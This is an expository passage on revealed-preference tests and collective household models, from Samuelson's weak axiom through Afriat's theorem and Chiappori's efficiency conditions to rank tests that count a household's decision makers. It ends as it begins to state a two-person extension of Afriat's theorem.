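# Collective household models and revealed-preference tests for choices made by several decision makers

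## Revealed preference and the household as one decision maker (1938–1982)

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they buy. They record the price of each good and the quantity bought on each occasion, and use these records to test theories of how buyers choose. In the standard theory, the buyer has one utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every combination of goods, with higher numbers for combinations the buyer likes better. The buyer always chooses the affordable combination with the highest number.

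A couple may keep one shopping list while its two members want different things. The collective household model, which the French economist Pierre-André Chiappori set out in papers of 1988 and 1992, therefore describes a household as several people, each with their own utility function, who choose so that no member could be made better off without making another worse off. Using only prices and quantities, economists can test whether one utility maximiser could have made all the purchases in a household's record or whether it takes several to account for them. They developed these tests first for individual shoppers and then for couples. Engineers have since used them to look for coordination in simulated radar networks, and AI systems made of several parts are a possible next subject. All these tests build on the test for a single decision maker, which economists developed between 1938 and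 1982.

### Budgets, bundles and a contradiction

Suppose there are n goods. A bundle q lists the quantity of each good, and p lists their prices. The bundle costs p·q, the sum of each price times its quantity. An observation consists of a list of prices and the bundle the buyer chose at those prices, and a data set has T observations. The budget in an observation is the amount the buyer spent, so the buyer could also have chosen any other bundle that cost no more at those prices.

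If a buyer chose the bundle qₜ at prices pₜ when another bundle q would have cost the same or less, economists say that qₜ is directly revealed preferred to q. The preference is strict if q would have cost strictly less. The buyer could then have taken q and spent the change on a little more of everything, so a utility maximiser who chose qₜ instead must value it above q. This strict inference assumes that the buyer always wants more of something. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some assumption of this kind, no record of purchases could contradict utility maximisation, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything.

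For example, a household buys two goods on two occasions. At prices (1, 2) it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices (2, 1) it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second.

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10, bought |

In the first observation, the household paid 10 for (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) for 8, so any utility function that explains the choice must rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). In the second, it paid 10 for (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) for 8, which requires the opposite ranking. The household buys more of whichever good is more expensive, and no single utility function can explain both choices.

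### From Samuelson to Houthakker

The American economist Paul Samuelson began the subject in 1938. He complained in the journal *Economica* that economists claimed to have dropped the notion of utility, yet even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from choices instead. His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a buyer who reveals a preference for one bundle over another should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. The household in the table violates this condition.

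The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time. It excludes cycles of length two, but at first nobody knew whether that was enough to guarantee an underlying preference (Peters and Wakker 1996). It is enough when there are only two goods. In 1950 the Dutch-born economist Hendrik Houthakker called that an "unrealistic case" and set out to generalise Samuelson's idea to any number of goods.

A record with three goods and three observations shows what can go wrong.

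| Prices | Cost of (2, 1, 0) | Cost of (0, 2, 1) | Cost of (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 3) | 8, bought | 7 | 9 |
| (3, 3, 2) | 9 | 8, bought | 7 |
| (2, 3, 3) | 7 | 9 | 8, bought |

Any two of the rows are consistent with each other. For example, the buyer in the first row prefers (2, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 1), but in the second row (2, 1, 0) costs 9 and the budget is 8, so the second choice does not contradict the first. All three rows together are inconsistent, because the buyer prefers (2, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 1), (0, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 2), and (1, 0, 2) to (2, 1, 0). No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would have to give (2, 1, 0) a higher number than itself.

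Houthakker's answer was the strong axiom of revealed preference, which excludes cycles of every length among different bundles. The French mathematician Jean Ville had reached the same result in 1946. The result is seriously limited as a test of real purchases because it requires data that nobody has for any shopper. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) note in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that both Samuelson and Houthakker assumed an observer who knows the buyer's entire demand function, meaning what the buyer would purchase at every possible combination of prices and budget.

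### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat removed the limitation in 1967 by asking what follows from a finite list of observations. His condition, which he called cyclical consistency, is slightly weaker than the strong axiom. Varian renamed it in 1982, and it has been the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, ever since:

> If qᵢ is revealed preferred to qⱼ, directly or through a chain, then pⱼ·qⱼ ≤ pⱼ·qᵢ.

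GARP requires that when the buyer chose the less preferred bundle, the more preferred one was not strictly cheaper. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, it allows ties, since a buyer may be indifferent between two bundles and take either.

Afriat proved that a data set satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function rationalises it, which means that in every observation the chosen bundle has at least as high a utility as anything else the buyer could have afforded. He also showed that both statements are equivalent to a third, about numbers. For each observation t, find a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

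> Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ).

These are the Afriat inequalities, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain as follows. Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in observation t, and λₜ is the marginal utility of income there, meaning the extra utility from one more unit of money. If the utility function is concave, so that extra units matter less and less, its graph never rises above any of its tangents. At a chosen bundle, the tangent's slope for each good equals λₜ times that good's price, which is the usual condition for spending the budget optimally. Together, these two facts imply the inequalities.

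The proof of equivalence runs in a circle with three steps, and the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give is short enough to follow.

A utility maximiser never violates GARP. A violation would require a chain of revealed preferences that led from one bundle through others and back to the first, with at least one strict step. Utility could not rise at any step and would have to fall at a strict one, so the first bundle would have a higher utility than itself, which is impossible.

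The hard step is getting from GARP to the inequalities. We sort the observations into tiers, with those whose bundles nothing else in the data beats at the top, and give everything in the top tier U = 0 and λ = 1. Then we work down tier by tier. Each new tier gets a U low enough to satisfy the inequalities that use the U's and λ's of the tiers above. Each observation in it then gets a λ large enough to satisfy the inequalities between it and the higher tiers that use its own λ. A large enough λ always exists, because every bundle in a higher tier was too expensive when the buyer chose the lower one (had it been affordable, the lower bundle would be revealed preferred to it and the tiers would be wrong). The inequalities also hold within a tier, because all the U's there are equal and GARP guarantees that no bundle in the tier was strictly cheaper than the one the buyer chose.

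From the inequalities to a utility function. Define

> U(q) = the smallest, over all observations t, of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(q − qₜ).

Each term is a plane that rises with every good, and U at any bundle is the value of the lowest plane there. The inequalities imply that U equals Uₜ at the bundle bought in observation t. For any bundle q that was affordable in that observation, pₜ·(q − qₜ) is zero or negative, so U is at most Uₜ. The buyer therefore made the best available choice in every observation.

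For the two-good household, the inequalities give U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ's. If the household swaps its purchases, buying (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), each bundle costs 8 when chosen and 10 at the other prices. The inequalities then hold with both U's equal to 0 and both λ's equal to 1. The formula gives a utility function that fits these choices, the smaller of q₁ + 2q₂ − 8 and 2q₁ + q₂ − 8, where q₁ and q₂ are here the quantities of the two goods.

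This construction produces a utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave, which economists call well-behaved. If any utility function that always rises with a little more of something fits the data, a well-behaved one fits too, so a shopper's purchases from ordinary budgets can never show that the shopper's utility lacks one of these properties, such as concavity.

### Varian's check

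The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so a computer can look for a solution by linear programming. In 1982 the economist Hal Varian gave a more direct, two-step procedure that checks GARP itself.

1. Make a table with a row and a column for each observation. Write 1 in row i, column j, if qⱼ cost no more than qᵢ at the prices pᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Then fill in the chains with an algorithm that Stephen Warshall had published in 1962: take each observation k in turn as a go-between, and wherever there is a 1 from i to k and a 1 from k to j, write a 1 from i to j. After one pass through all the go-betweens the table contains every chain, however long.
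2. For every 1 in the finished table, compare two expenditures: what the buyer spent in observation j, and what qᵢ would have cost at the same prices. If qᵢ was strictly cheaper, the data violate GARP.

Apart from the diagonal, the table for the three-good record starts with 1s only from observation 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. Warshall's algorithm adds the rest, including a 1 from observation 1 to observation 3. That 1 comes only from the chain, because (1, 0, 2) cost 9 in the first observation and the buyer had 8 to spend. The second step then finds that (2, 1, 0), preferred to (1, 0, 2) through the chain, cost 7 when the buyer paid 8 for (1, 0, 2), so the record fails the test. The work grows with the cube of the number of observations, so a household seen eight times needs about five hundred elementary steps, which is trivial for a computer.

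Passing GARP shows only that some utility function fits the purchases, and one always will if each budget contains everything in the budget before it and the buyer uses up each budget. Failures can also mislead when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who takes one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). This violates GARP, yet a buyer who wants as many units as possible could have made these choices, since the money saved by choosing the cheaper good would not have bought another unit of either. The problem disappears if the buyer can also spend on something divisible, even something the economist does not observe, because any money saved could then buy more of something the buyer wants. Whole units don't explain the violation by the two-good household above, which could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and had 2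 left, enough for another unit of either good.

### The household as one decision maker

The theorem does not require the buyer to be one person, so it can also be applied to a household. The unitary model treats a household of several people as one decision maker with one utility function U(q), which makes Varian's check on the household's purchases a test of the model. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) uses GARP this way, as the necessary and sufficient condition for a household's purchases to be consistent with a single decision maker.

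The unitary model also implies income pooling, meaning that purchases depend on the household's total income, not on who receives it. The household chooses q to maximize U(q) subject to p·q ≤ y, where y is the total it has to spend. If two members bring in y₁ and y₂, only the sum y = y₁ + y₂ appears in the problem. Moving a benefit payment from the husband's account to the wife's leaves the sum unchanged, so it should not change what the household buys. When members choose their hours of work, the prediction covers only income that does not depend on working, because a wage is also the price of a person's time. Unlike a GARP test, a test of income pooling requires data on which member received the money.

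A couple could satisfy the unitary model even if the two members had different preferences. One member might always decide, or the two might bargain with a fixed balance of power, in which case, as Cherchye and colleagues note, their separate utility functions combine into one.

If the balance does move, a weaker form of rationality, Pareto efficiency, may still apply. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no affordable alternative makes one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose that in the two-good household one member, Ann, cares only about the first good and the other, Bob, only about the second. At prices (1, 2) the bundle (2, 4) spends 2 on Ann and 8 on Bob. This choice is efficient because they have used the whole budget, so more for Ann would mean less for Bob. At prices (2, 1) the bundle (4, 2) spends 8 on Ann and 2 on Bob, and it is efficient for the same reason.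 No single utility function fits both purchases, but they are consistent with two people who choose efficiently and change how they divide their money. Efficiency does not determine that division, since spending all 10 on Bob would also have been efficient. One person whose tastes changed between the two shopping trips could also have made these purchases.

Economists came to doubt that a couple has one utility function partly on principle, since preferences belong to individuals and combining two people's preferences into one household's requires a strong assumption. Studies from the 1990s onward added to the doubt by finding that the unitary model fitted couples badly but fitted people who lived alone well enough.

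## Chiappori's collective model and its restrictions on demand (1988–2009)

The first economists to give husband and wife separate utility functions also specified how the couple reached decisions. Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown in 1980, and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney in 1981, treated marriage as a cooperative game in which the couple bargain over what to buy. Each spouse has a threat point, the utility he or she would get if they failed to agree, for instance after a divorce. Under John Nash's solution, the couple choose whatever maximises the product of their gains over the threat points, (Uᴬ − Tᴬ)(Uᴮ − Tᴮ), where U is each spouse's utility and T is each spouse's threat point.

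To test a Nash bargaining model of the household, an economist has to assume both Nash's formula and particular threat points. Divorce is the obvious candidate, but Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak proposed in 1993 that a couple who disagree about small things may stop cooperating and stay married. If the couple's purchases contradict the model, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Chiappori (1988), in *Rational Household Labor Supply*, modelled the household as two people who reach Pareto-efficient decisions, and assumed nothing about how they reach them. The Nash solution is efficient, so the bargaining models are special cases of his model. He justified efficiency by arguing that two people who live together and know each other's tastes should not keep passing up changes that would help one of them without hurting the other. This argument is less convincing for couples who hide things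 from each other.

### Weights on two utilities

Ann and Bob from the earlier example can stand for any couple. In the collective model they choose as if they solved

> maximise Uᴬ + μ(p, y)·Uᴮ, subject to p·(qᴬ + qᴮ + Q) ≤ y.

Here qᴬ and qᴮ list what Ann and Bob each consume privately; Q lists public goods such as heating, which both enjoy at once; and y is their total budget. The economist sees only the sum, q = qᴬ + qᴮ + Q. Bob's Pareto weight is μ, and Ann's is fixed at 1.

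A choice that solves this problem with a positive μ must be efficient, because any change that helped one of them without hurting the other would raise the sum. The converse holds if both utility functions are concave. The pairs of utilities that the couple can reach with their budget then form a region that bulges outwards, so at any point on its outer edge there is a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the μ for which the point is the best choice. For the Nash solution, μ equals (Uᴬ − Tᴬ)/(Uᴮ − Tᴮ), Ann's gain from the agreement divided by Bob's.

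Economists interpret μ as Bob's bargaining power. Its size means little by itself, because doubling Bob's utility function and halving μ would leave all the couple's choices the same. Changes in μ do matter, and μ may depend on prices, including wages, and on income. A rise in Bob's wage improves his prospects outside the marriage, which may give him more say within it.

If μ were fixed, the collective model would reduce to the unitary one. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, emphasise that a collective household can still maximise an objective, but one that changes with its circumstances.

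Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 to spend on two goods, both priced at 1. Ann's utility is 0.8 ln q₁ + 0.2 ln q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities she consumes, and Bob's is 0.2 ln q₁ + 0.8 ln q₂, where they are the quantities he consumes. People with logarithmic utilities like these spend a fixed fraction of their money on each good, so Ann spends 80% of hers on the first good and Bob spends 20% of his. If the household maximises Ann's utility plus μ times Bob's, Ann gets 100/(1 + μ) to spend and Bob gets the rest.

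| Bob's weight μ | Ann's money | Bob's money | First good, Ann | First good, Bob | First good, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

When Bob's weight triples, the household's purchases of the first good fall from 50 to 35, even though prices and income are unchanged. This is consistent with GARP, because both bundles cost 100 on both occasions and the axiom allows ties. But it is inconsistent with a demand function, which assigns one bundle to each combination of prices and income. The tests in this section all use demand functions.

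### Sharing the budget

How much the model implies about purchases depends on what the members care about, and economists distinguish three cases. Egoistic members care only about their own consumption, including the public goods they use. Caring members also want each other to be happy. Ann's overall utility then rises with both Uᴬ and Uᴮ, but she does not mind whether Bob's happiness comes from cigarettes or books. In the general case, anything one member consumes can enter the other's utility directly, so Ann may mind Bob's cigarettes.

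Results about egoistic members also hold for caring ones, because any allocation that is efficient for caring members would also be efficient if they were egoistic. If it were not, another allocation would raise Uᴬ without lowering Uᴮ, or the reverse, and both caring members would prefer it.

When both members are egoistic and all goods are private, efficiency is equivalent to the couple dividing their money and each spending a share as he or she likes. Economists call this division, as a function of prices and income, the sharing rule.

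Dividing the money leads to an efficient outcome. Suppose it didn't. Then some other affordable allocation would make, say, Ann better off and Bob no worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her share, or she would have bought it already. Bob's must cost at least his share, or he could have bought it and had money left to buy more. Together the two bundles cost more than the budget, which contradicts the assumption that they were affordable.

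Conversely, for any efficient allocation, each person's share can be defined as the cost of their bundle. If Ann preferred another bundle that cost the same, the household could buy it for her without changing Bob's, so the original allocation would not have been efficient.

In the example, the sharing rule gives Ann 50 when μ is 1 and 25 when it is 3. Unlike μ, a share is an amount of money, so it does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility function. The couple does not have to hand out allowances, only to choose as if they did. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, note that the equivalence holds only when all goods are private. If Ann and Bob each paid for heating out of their own share, each would ignore the benefit to the other, and together they would buy too little of it.

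### Recovering the shares from hours of work

Economists rarely know who in a household ate what, but labour surveys record how many hours each person works. Chiappori (1992), in *Collective Labor Supply and Welfare*, used this to infer more than total purchases alone would allow. In his model, two egoistic or caring people each choose between leisure and private consumption, with no public goods. The economist observes each person's wage and hours, but only the total of their consumption.

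Let w₁ be Ann's wage, w₂ Bob's, and y, for the moment, the income they receive without working. They divide y so that Ann gets ρ(w₁, w₂, y) and Bob gets y − ρ. Each then chooses hours of work:

> h₁ = H₁(w₁, ρ) and h₂ = H₂(w₂, y − ρ).

Bob's wage affects Ann's hours only by changing her share, and so does y. Suppose Ann works half an hour less when Bob's wage goes up by one unit, and a quarter of an hour less when y goes up by one unit. Then Bob's wage must have changed her share by twice as much as y did. In general, the ratio of the two effects on Ann's hours, and the corresponding ratio for Bob, are

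> R₁ = (∂h₁/∂w₂) / (∂h₁/∂y) = (∂ρ/∂w₂) / (∂ρ/∂y)
>
> R₂ = (∂h₂/∂w₁) / (∂h₂/∂y) = −(∂ρ/∂w₁) / (1 − ∂ρ/∂y).

The economist can measure R₁ and R₂, which gives two equations for three unknown slopes of ρ. A third equation comes from the fact that the order of differentiation does not matter, so that differentiating ρ by w₁ and then by w₂ must give the same result as the reverse. Substituting the two ratios into this condition gives

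> ∂ρ/∂y = (R₁ ∂R₂/∂y − ∂R₂/∂w₂) / (R₁ ∂R₂/∂y − ∂R₂/∂w₂ + ∂R₁/∂w₁ − R₂ ∂R₁/∂y),

as long as the denominator isn't zero. Everything on the right can be computed from observed hours. The other two slopes follow from R₁ and R₂, and ρ itself follows up to an added constant.

Data on hours worked cannot determine the constant. Ann and Bob would work the same hours as before if Ann received 10 more in every situation and Bob 10 less, provided their utility functions also changed so that Ann valued each level of consumption as she had valued 10 less, and Bob as he had valued 10 more. The method can therefore show how much of a pay rise goes to each person, but not whether the couple's division was equal to begin with. Later revealed-preference methods put bounds on the shares themselves.

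The same equations make the model testable, because the three slopes must all belong to one function, and not every pair of labour supply functions allows this. The tests need no particular formula for preferences, but they require smooth labour supply functions, which economists in practice estimate by choosing a formula.

Blundell, Chiappori and colleagues (2005), in *Collective Labour Supply*, adapted the model to British couples, using surveys from 1978 to 2001. Almost all the men with jobs worked full time, so they modelled the husband's choice as whether to work and the wife's as how many hours to work. They excluded couples with children because the model has no public goods, and spending on a child matters to both parents. Using simple linear or log-linear labour supply equations, they rejected the unitary model's restrictions but not the collective model's.

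They also found that the wife worked longer hours when her husband's potential wage was higher, even when he had no job. A jobless husband's potential wage adds nothing to the couple's budget, so in a unitary model it should not affect her hours. Her longer hours are what one would expect if his better prospects shifted money towards him. When he worked, an extra pound of his earnings raised his own consumption by about 81 pence, and he kept about 67 pence of an extra pound of unearned income. The evidence on jobless husbands is the most distinctive part of the study, but it is indirect, because the economists had to estimate these men's potential wages.

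### Prices and household demand

Martin Browning and Chiappori showed in 1998 that even when the economist observes only total purchases, not who consumed what, efficiency restricts how those purchases can respond to prices, whatever the members' preferences and whether the goods are private or public.

The test for a single buyer uses the Slutsky matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is

> Sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂y,

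the change in purchases of good i when good j becomes slightly more expensive and the buyer receives just enough extra money to afford the old bundle. For a utility maximiser this matrix is symmetric, so that a compensated rise in the price of tea affects purchases of coffee exactly as much as a compensated rise in the price of coffee affects purchases of tea. It is also negative semidefinite, which implies among other things that a compensated price rise never increases purchases of the good itself.

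For a couple, demand has the form q = f(p, y, μ(p, y)). A price now has a direct effect on purchases and another effect through μ. By the chain rule,

> Sᵢⱼ = [∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂y] + (∂fᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂μ/∂y).

The expression in square brackets is the Slutsky entry for a household whose μ is fixed. Such a household is unitary, so these entries form a symmetric, negative semidefinite matrix, Σ. The remaining term is the product uᵢvⱼ, where uᵢ is the effect of Bob's power on purchases of good i, and vⱼ is the effect of a compensated rise in price j on Bob's power. These products form a matrix, uvᵀ, which has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. Therefore, S = Σ + uvᵀ.

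The rank restriction holds because Bob's power is a single number. Suppose that when his power increases, the household buys four fewer theatre tickets and two more bottles of wine. Then any price change that strengthens him will change purchases in that proportion, in addition to the ordinary response to prices. The prices of heating and bread may affect his power by different amounts, but the resulting changes in purchases will be in the same proportion.

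An economist can check this without separating Σ from uvᵀ. Swap the rows and columns of S and subtract the result from S. The symmetric part disappears and leaves

> D = S − Sᵀ = uvᵀ − vuᵀ,

which has rank zero for one buyer and at most two for an efficient couple.

With fewer than five goods, D would have a rank this low whatever the household did. D's rank is always even, because each entry is minus its mirror image. The rank is also below the number of goods, because spending has to add up to the budget and multiplying all prices and the budget by the same number has to leave purchases unchanged. With three or four goods the rank therefore can't exceed two, and it could reach four only with five or more. This is why Blundell and colleagues say that efficiency with general preferences is testable only with at least five goods. Chiappori's labour supply model needs only three because the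 economist knows whose leisure is whose.

Browning and Chiappori applied the test to Canadian surveys of household spending. They could not reject symmetry for people living alone, rejected it for couples, and did not reject the weaker rank condition for the same couples. A test of symmetry requires a formula for demand, and the wrong formula could produce asymmetry that no real household has. The results for single people are some evidence against this explanation, because the wrong formula should have led to rejection for them too, provided the samples were large enough to detect it. The failure to reject the rank condition for couples is less informative, because that condition allows everything that symmetry allows and more.

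The formula was a Quadratic Almost Ideal Demand System, in which each good's budget share depends on the logarithms of prices, the logarithm of total spending, and the square of that last logarithm. The condition on S then reduces to the same condition on the matrix of price coefficients, so the economist tests whether that matrix minus its transpose has rank two or less.

The result extends to any group with M members. Such a group has M − 1 weights relative to the remaining member's, so S is a symmetric negative semidefinite matrix plus one of rank at most M − 1, and D has rank at most 2(M − 1). The rank of D therefore gives a lower bound on the number of members. Chiappori and Ekeland also proved the converse. If a smooth demand function satisfies the condition near some combination of prices, then there are M people with well-behaved preferences, and Pareto weights for them, whose efficient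 choices produce that demand nearby. The proof works only in a small neighbourhood, and they strongly suspected that the result would not hold for all prices at once.

Chiappori and Ekeland concluded from this that if a group has at least as many members as there are goods, efficiency implies nothing beyond spending the whole budget, because any smooth demand function that spends the whole budget and meets a mild technical condition fits some efficient group of that size. They also concluded that with fewer members than goods, no efficient group could have certain demand functions, such as one where compensated price rises always lead to larger purchases.

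Total purchases also can't show whether the goods are private or public. In the example of Ann and Bob, if both goods were public, the weighted sum would be (0.8 + 0.2μ) ln Q₁ + (0.2 + 0.8μ) ln Q₂. The household would again buy 50 units of the first good when μ is 1 and 35 when it is 3, but Ann and Bob's welfare would be very different because each would enjoy all of it instead of dividing it between them.

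An economist cannot tell from total purchases whether a household uses its goods to produce something else, such as meals, without knowing more about the production. If a household turned everything it bought into one final good and then divided that good, all its members would want as much of it as possible, so the household would pass the test for a single buyer regardless of its size.

In 2009, Chiappori and Ekeland treated the recovery of members' preferences and decisions as a separate question from testability. They found that general preferences can't be recovered from total purchases alone, but that recovery is usually possible if for each member there is at least one good that he or she does not consume. Leisure plays this role in the labour supply model, since Ann does not consume Bob's leisure and he does not consume hers.

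### Variables that shift only bargaining power

Many surveys record purchases at a single time and place, where everyone faces the same prices, so economists cannot use them to estimate the Slutsky matrix. They can still test efficiency if they observe distribution factors, variables that affect how a household decides but change neither its members' preferences nor its budget, such as the wife's share of a given household income. In the unitary model, distribution factors have no effect on purchases, and income pooling is a special case of this.

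Studies from around 1990 onwards rejected income pooling one after another. One objection was that income may not be a pure distribution factor, because people who earn more may also have different tastes. Economists therefore looked for factors that households do not control:

- Duncan Thomas and colleagues found in Indonesia that the division of wealth between husband and wife at the time of marriage affected their children's health.
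- Esther Duflo studied a South African reform that gave pensions to many elderly black people who had not had them before. Its effect on children's nutrition depended on whether the pensioner was a man or a woman.
- Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix (2002), in *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply*, used American data for 1988 and took the ratio of men to women and the divorce laws as distribution factors. Conditions more favourable to women went with fewer hours of work for wives and more for husbands, and the data did not contradict the collective model's restrictions.

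These findings count against the unitary model, but an inefficient couple could also respond to a pension or a divorce law. To test efficiency itself, an economist needs at least two distribution factors. Call them z₁ and z₂. At fixed prices, demand for good i is fᵢ(y, μ(y, z₁, z₂)), so

> (∂qᵢ/∂z₁) / (∂qᵢ/∂z₂) = (∂μ/∂z₁) / (∂μ/∂z₂).

The right-hand side does not depend on the good, so the ratio must be the same for all goods. Suppose that when the wife's share of income rises by a tenth, a couple spends 6 more on children's clothes and 3 less on tobacco. If a change in divorce law leads the same couple to spend 2 more on children's clothes, it must also lead them to spend 1 less on tobacco.

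Bourguignon and colleagues proved that this condition, called proportionality, is sufficient as well as necessary. Locally, any demands that satisfy it could have come from two people who choose efficiently. With only one distribution factor, every set of demands satisfies it. They also showed that, if prices never vary, a household whose weights depend only on its total income cannot be distinguished from a unitary one, so without distribution factors there would be nothing to test.

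The test has an equivalent form that is easier to use. Since the distribution factors act only through μ, spending on any good that responds to μ carries all the relevant information about their effect. Among couples with the same income who spend the same amount on tobacco, for example, the remaining distribution factors should have no effect on other purchases. Economists can check this one good at a time. But tobacco spending is itself a choice, so the estimate needs an outside variable that affects tobacco spending and is unrelated to the couple's unmeasured tastes. A good one may be hard to find.

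Neither version needs a functional form in theory, because the condition concerns only slopes. To estimate the slopes, economists usually assume one. For example, Bourguignon and colleagues consider demands of the form

> qᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ y + cᵢ y ln y + dᵢ ln z₁ + eᵢ ln z₂.

Efficiency then requires dᵢ/eᵢ to be the same for every good. If all the goods are private and the members are egoistic or caring, there is also a sharing rule, and the cᵢ's must be proportional to the dᵢ's and eᵢ's too. One distribution factor is then enough for a test. A bargaining model also restricts signs. If z₁ strengthens Bob's bargaining position and z₂ strengthens Ann's, dᵢ/eᵢ must be negative for every good. Browning and colleagues tested restrictions of this kind on Canadian data in 1994 and did not reject them.

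So many of these tests failed to reject efficiency that some economists began to doubt the tests. Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2015), in *How Falsifiable is the Collective Model?*, traced part of the problem to the proof of proportionality, which assumes that at least one distribution factor affects the demand for every good. This hardly ever holds in real data. Spending on electricity, for example, may not depend on who has more bargaining power. They showed that under efficiency the demand for each good must respond either to all of the factors or to none, and that the goods whose demand does respond must satisfy proportionality.

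They applied both versions to a 1999 survey of very poor rural households in Burkina Faso. The usual proportionality test did not reject efficiency for monogamous households, but their own test rejected it for both monogamous households and households with two wives. Chiappori and Ekeland's rank test, which checks how many independent effects the distribution factors have, also rejected efficiency for both. The 2018 version of the work adds a brief, informal review of earlier studies, which suggests that much of the published evidence for efficiency is inconsistent with their test. One survey in one country can't show that couples elsewhere are inefficient, but the many earlier failures to reject efficiency support it less strongly than they appear to.

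### Counting the people who decide

A household of three adults might have one, two or three decision makers. In *A Test of Collective Rationality for Multi-Person Households* (*Economics Letters*, 2001), Dauphin and Fortin (2000) showed how to find the number from distribution factors.

If a couple live with a grown-up child and all three have a say, the household has two relative weights, and distribution factors affect purchases only by changing those weights. Among households that spend the same on food, the weights can still vary in combinations that leave food spending unchanged, so the remaining factors may still affect other goods. Among households that also spend the same on tobacco, both weights are in general fixed, so the remaining factors have no effect. The number of decision makers is one more than the smallest number of goods that must be held constant before the remaining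 factors stop mattering. With three decision makers, two goods must be held constant, so the method needs at least three distribution factors, two to account for those goods and one to check whether any effect remains. The method assumes that the household's choices are efficient.

Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2005), in *Household consumption choices in the presence of several decision makers*, applied this method and the price test to 2,745 British families surveyed between 1982 and 1993. Each family was a married couple with a child aged 16 or over, and all three had an income. They estimated a Quadratic Almost Ideal Demand System for eleven kinds of everyday goods. Their three distribution factors were the husband's income and the gaps between his income and those of his wife and child.

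For prices, they tested the rank of the table of price coefficients minus its mirror image, which corresponds to D.

| Rank of the table | Consistent with | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one decision maker | 349.39 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | two | 204.03 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | three | 42.50 | 0.211 |

The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the matrix had the rank being tested. One or two decision makers are very unlikely, while three fit the data. The tests using distribution factors also pointed to three. With food held constant, these factors still affected other purchases, but with both food and tobacco held constant, the remaining factor had no significant effect in any of the equations.

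The price and income tests agree, which is encouraging because they use different variation in the data. But both depend on the same estimated demand system and the same formula. If the formula is wrong in a way that makes the price coefficients asymmetric, the method will count too many decision makers. The income factors have another weakness, because a family whose child earns well may eat out more often just because the child works long hours.

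The count can also be too low. If one member's weight never changes relative to another's, the second member adds nothing to the rank and the two look like one person. Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2010) therefore treated the rank as a minimum number of decision makers when they returned to British families of this kind in *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?* They found at least three decision makers in the full sample, in families with a child aged 16 to 21, and in families with a daughter. For families with a son, or with a child of 22 or older, they could establish only two. Sons and older children may still have a say, because these samples were smaller and the children's weights may have varied less.

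Dauphin and colleagues warn that all these results depend on the formula assumed for demand. Each family also appears only once in such a survey, so economists have to combine thousands of different households into one demand system and treat most of their differences in taste as random error. To avoid both assumptions, economists went back to revealed preference, which can test one household's purchases over time without a formula for demand.

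## Testing for several decision makers from prices and total purchases (2007–2010)

Chiappori's 1988 paper contained a revealed-preference test for couples, but it covered only their choice of working hours, where the economist knows whose leisure is whose, and only households without public goods. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) extended the approach to data on prices and the household's total purchases. With such data, the economist doesn't observe who consumed what, which goods the members shared, or whether they care about each other's consumption.

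The tests assume that the members choose efficiently, that each member's tastes stay the same, and that no member minds what another consumes. The last assumption sounds too strong for a couple in which one person smokes. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2005), in a draft of *The collective model of household consumption*, defended it by arguing that the non-smoker may care more about the smoker's pleasure than about the smoke, and that many smokers smoke outside.

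### Splitting bundles and prices

Personalised quantities x = (qᴬ, qᴮ, Q) divide Ann and Bob's bundle q into her consumption, his consumption and public consumption.

The price of a shared good can also be divided between the people who use it. Suppose heating costs a couple 10 a unit, and Ann would have paid up to 6 for the last unit they bought and Bob up to 4. These valuations add up to the price, as they must if the couple is efficient. If they added up to 12, another unit would be worth more to the couple than it cost, and they could split the cost so that both gained. If they added up to 8, both could gain by buying less. The 6 and the 4 are called personalised prices, or Lindahl prices after the economist Erik Lindahl.

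The same reasoning applies to private consumption, because Ann may care about Bob's dinner. Ann therefore has a list a, which contains a price for each good in each of the three uses, somewhere between zero and the market price. Bob's list b contains the remainder. If they care only about their own private consumption, Ann's price for her own dinner is the full market price and her price for Bob's is zero. Whatever the lists are, for any division x of any bundle q,

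> a·x + b·x = p·q.

The theorem of 2007 extends Afriat's to two people:

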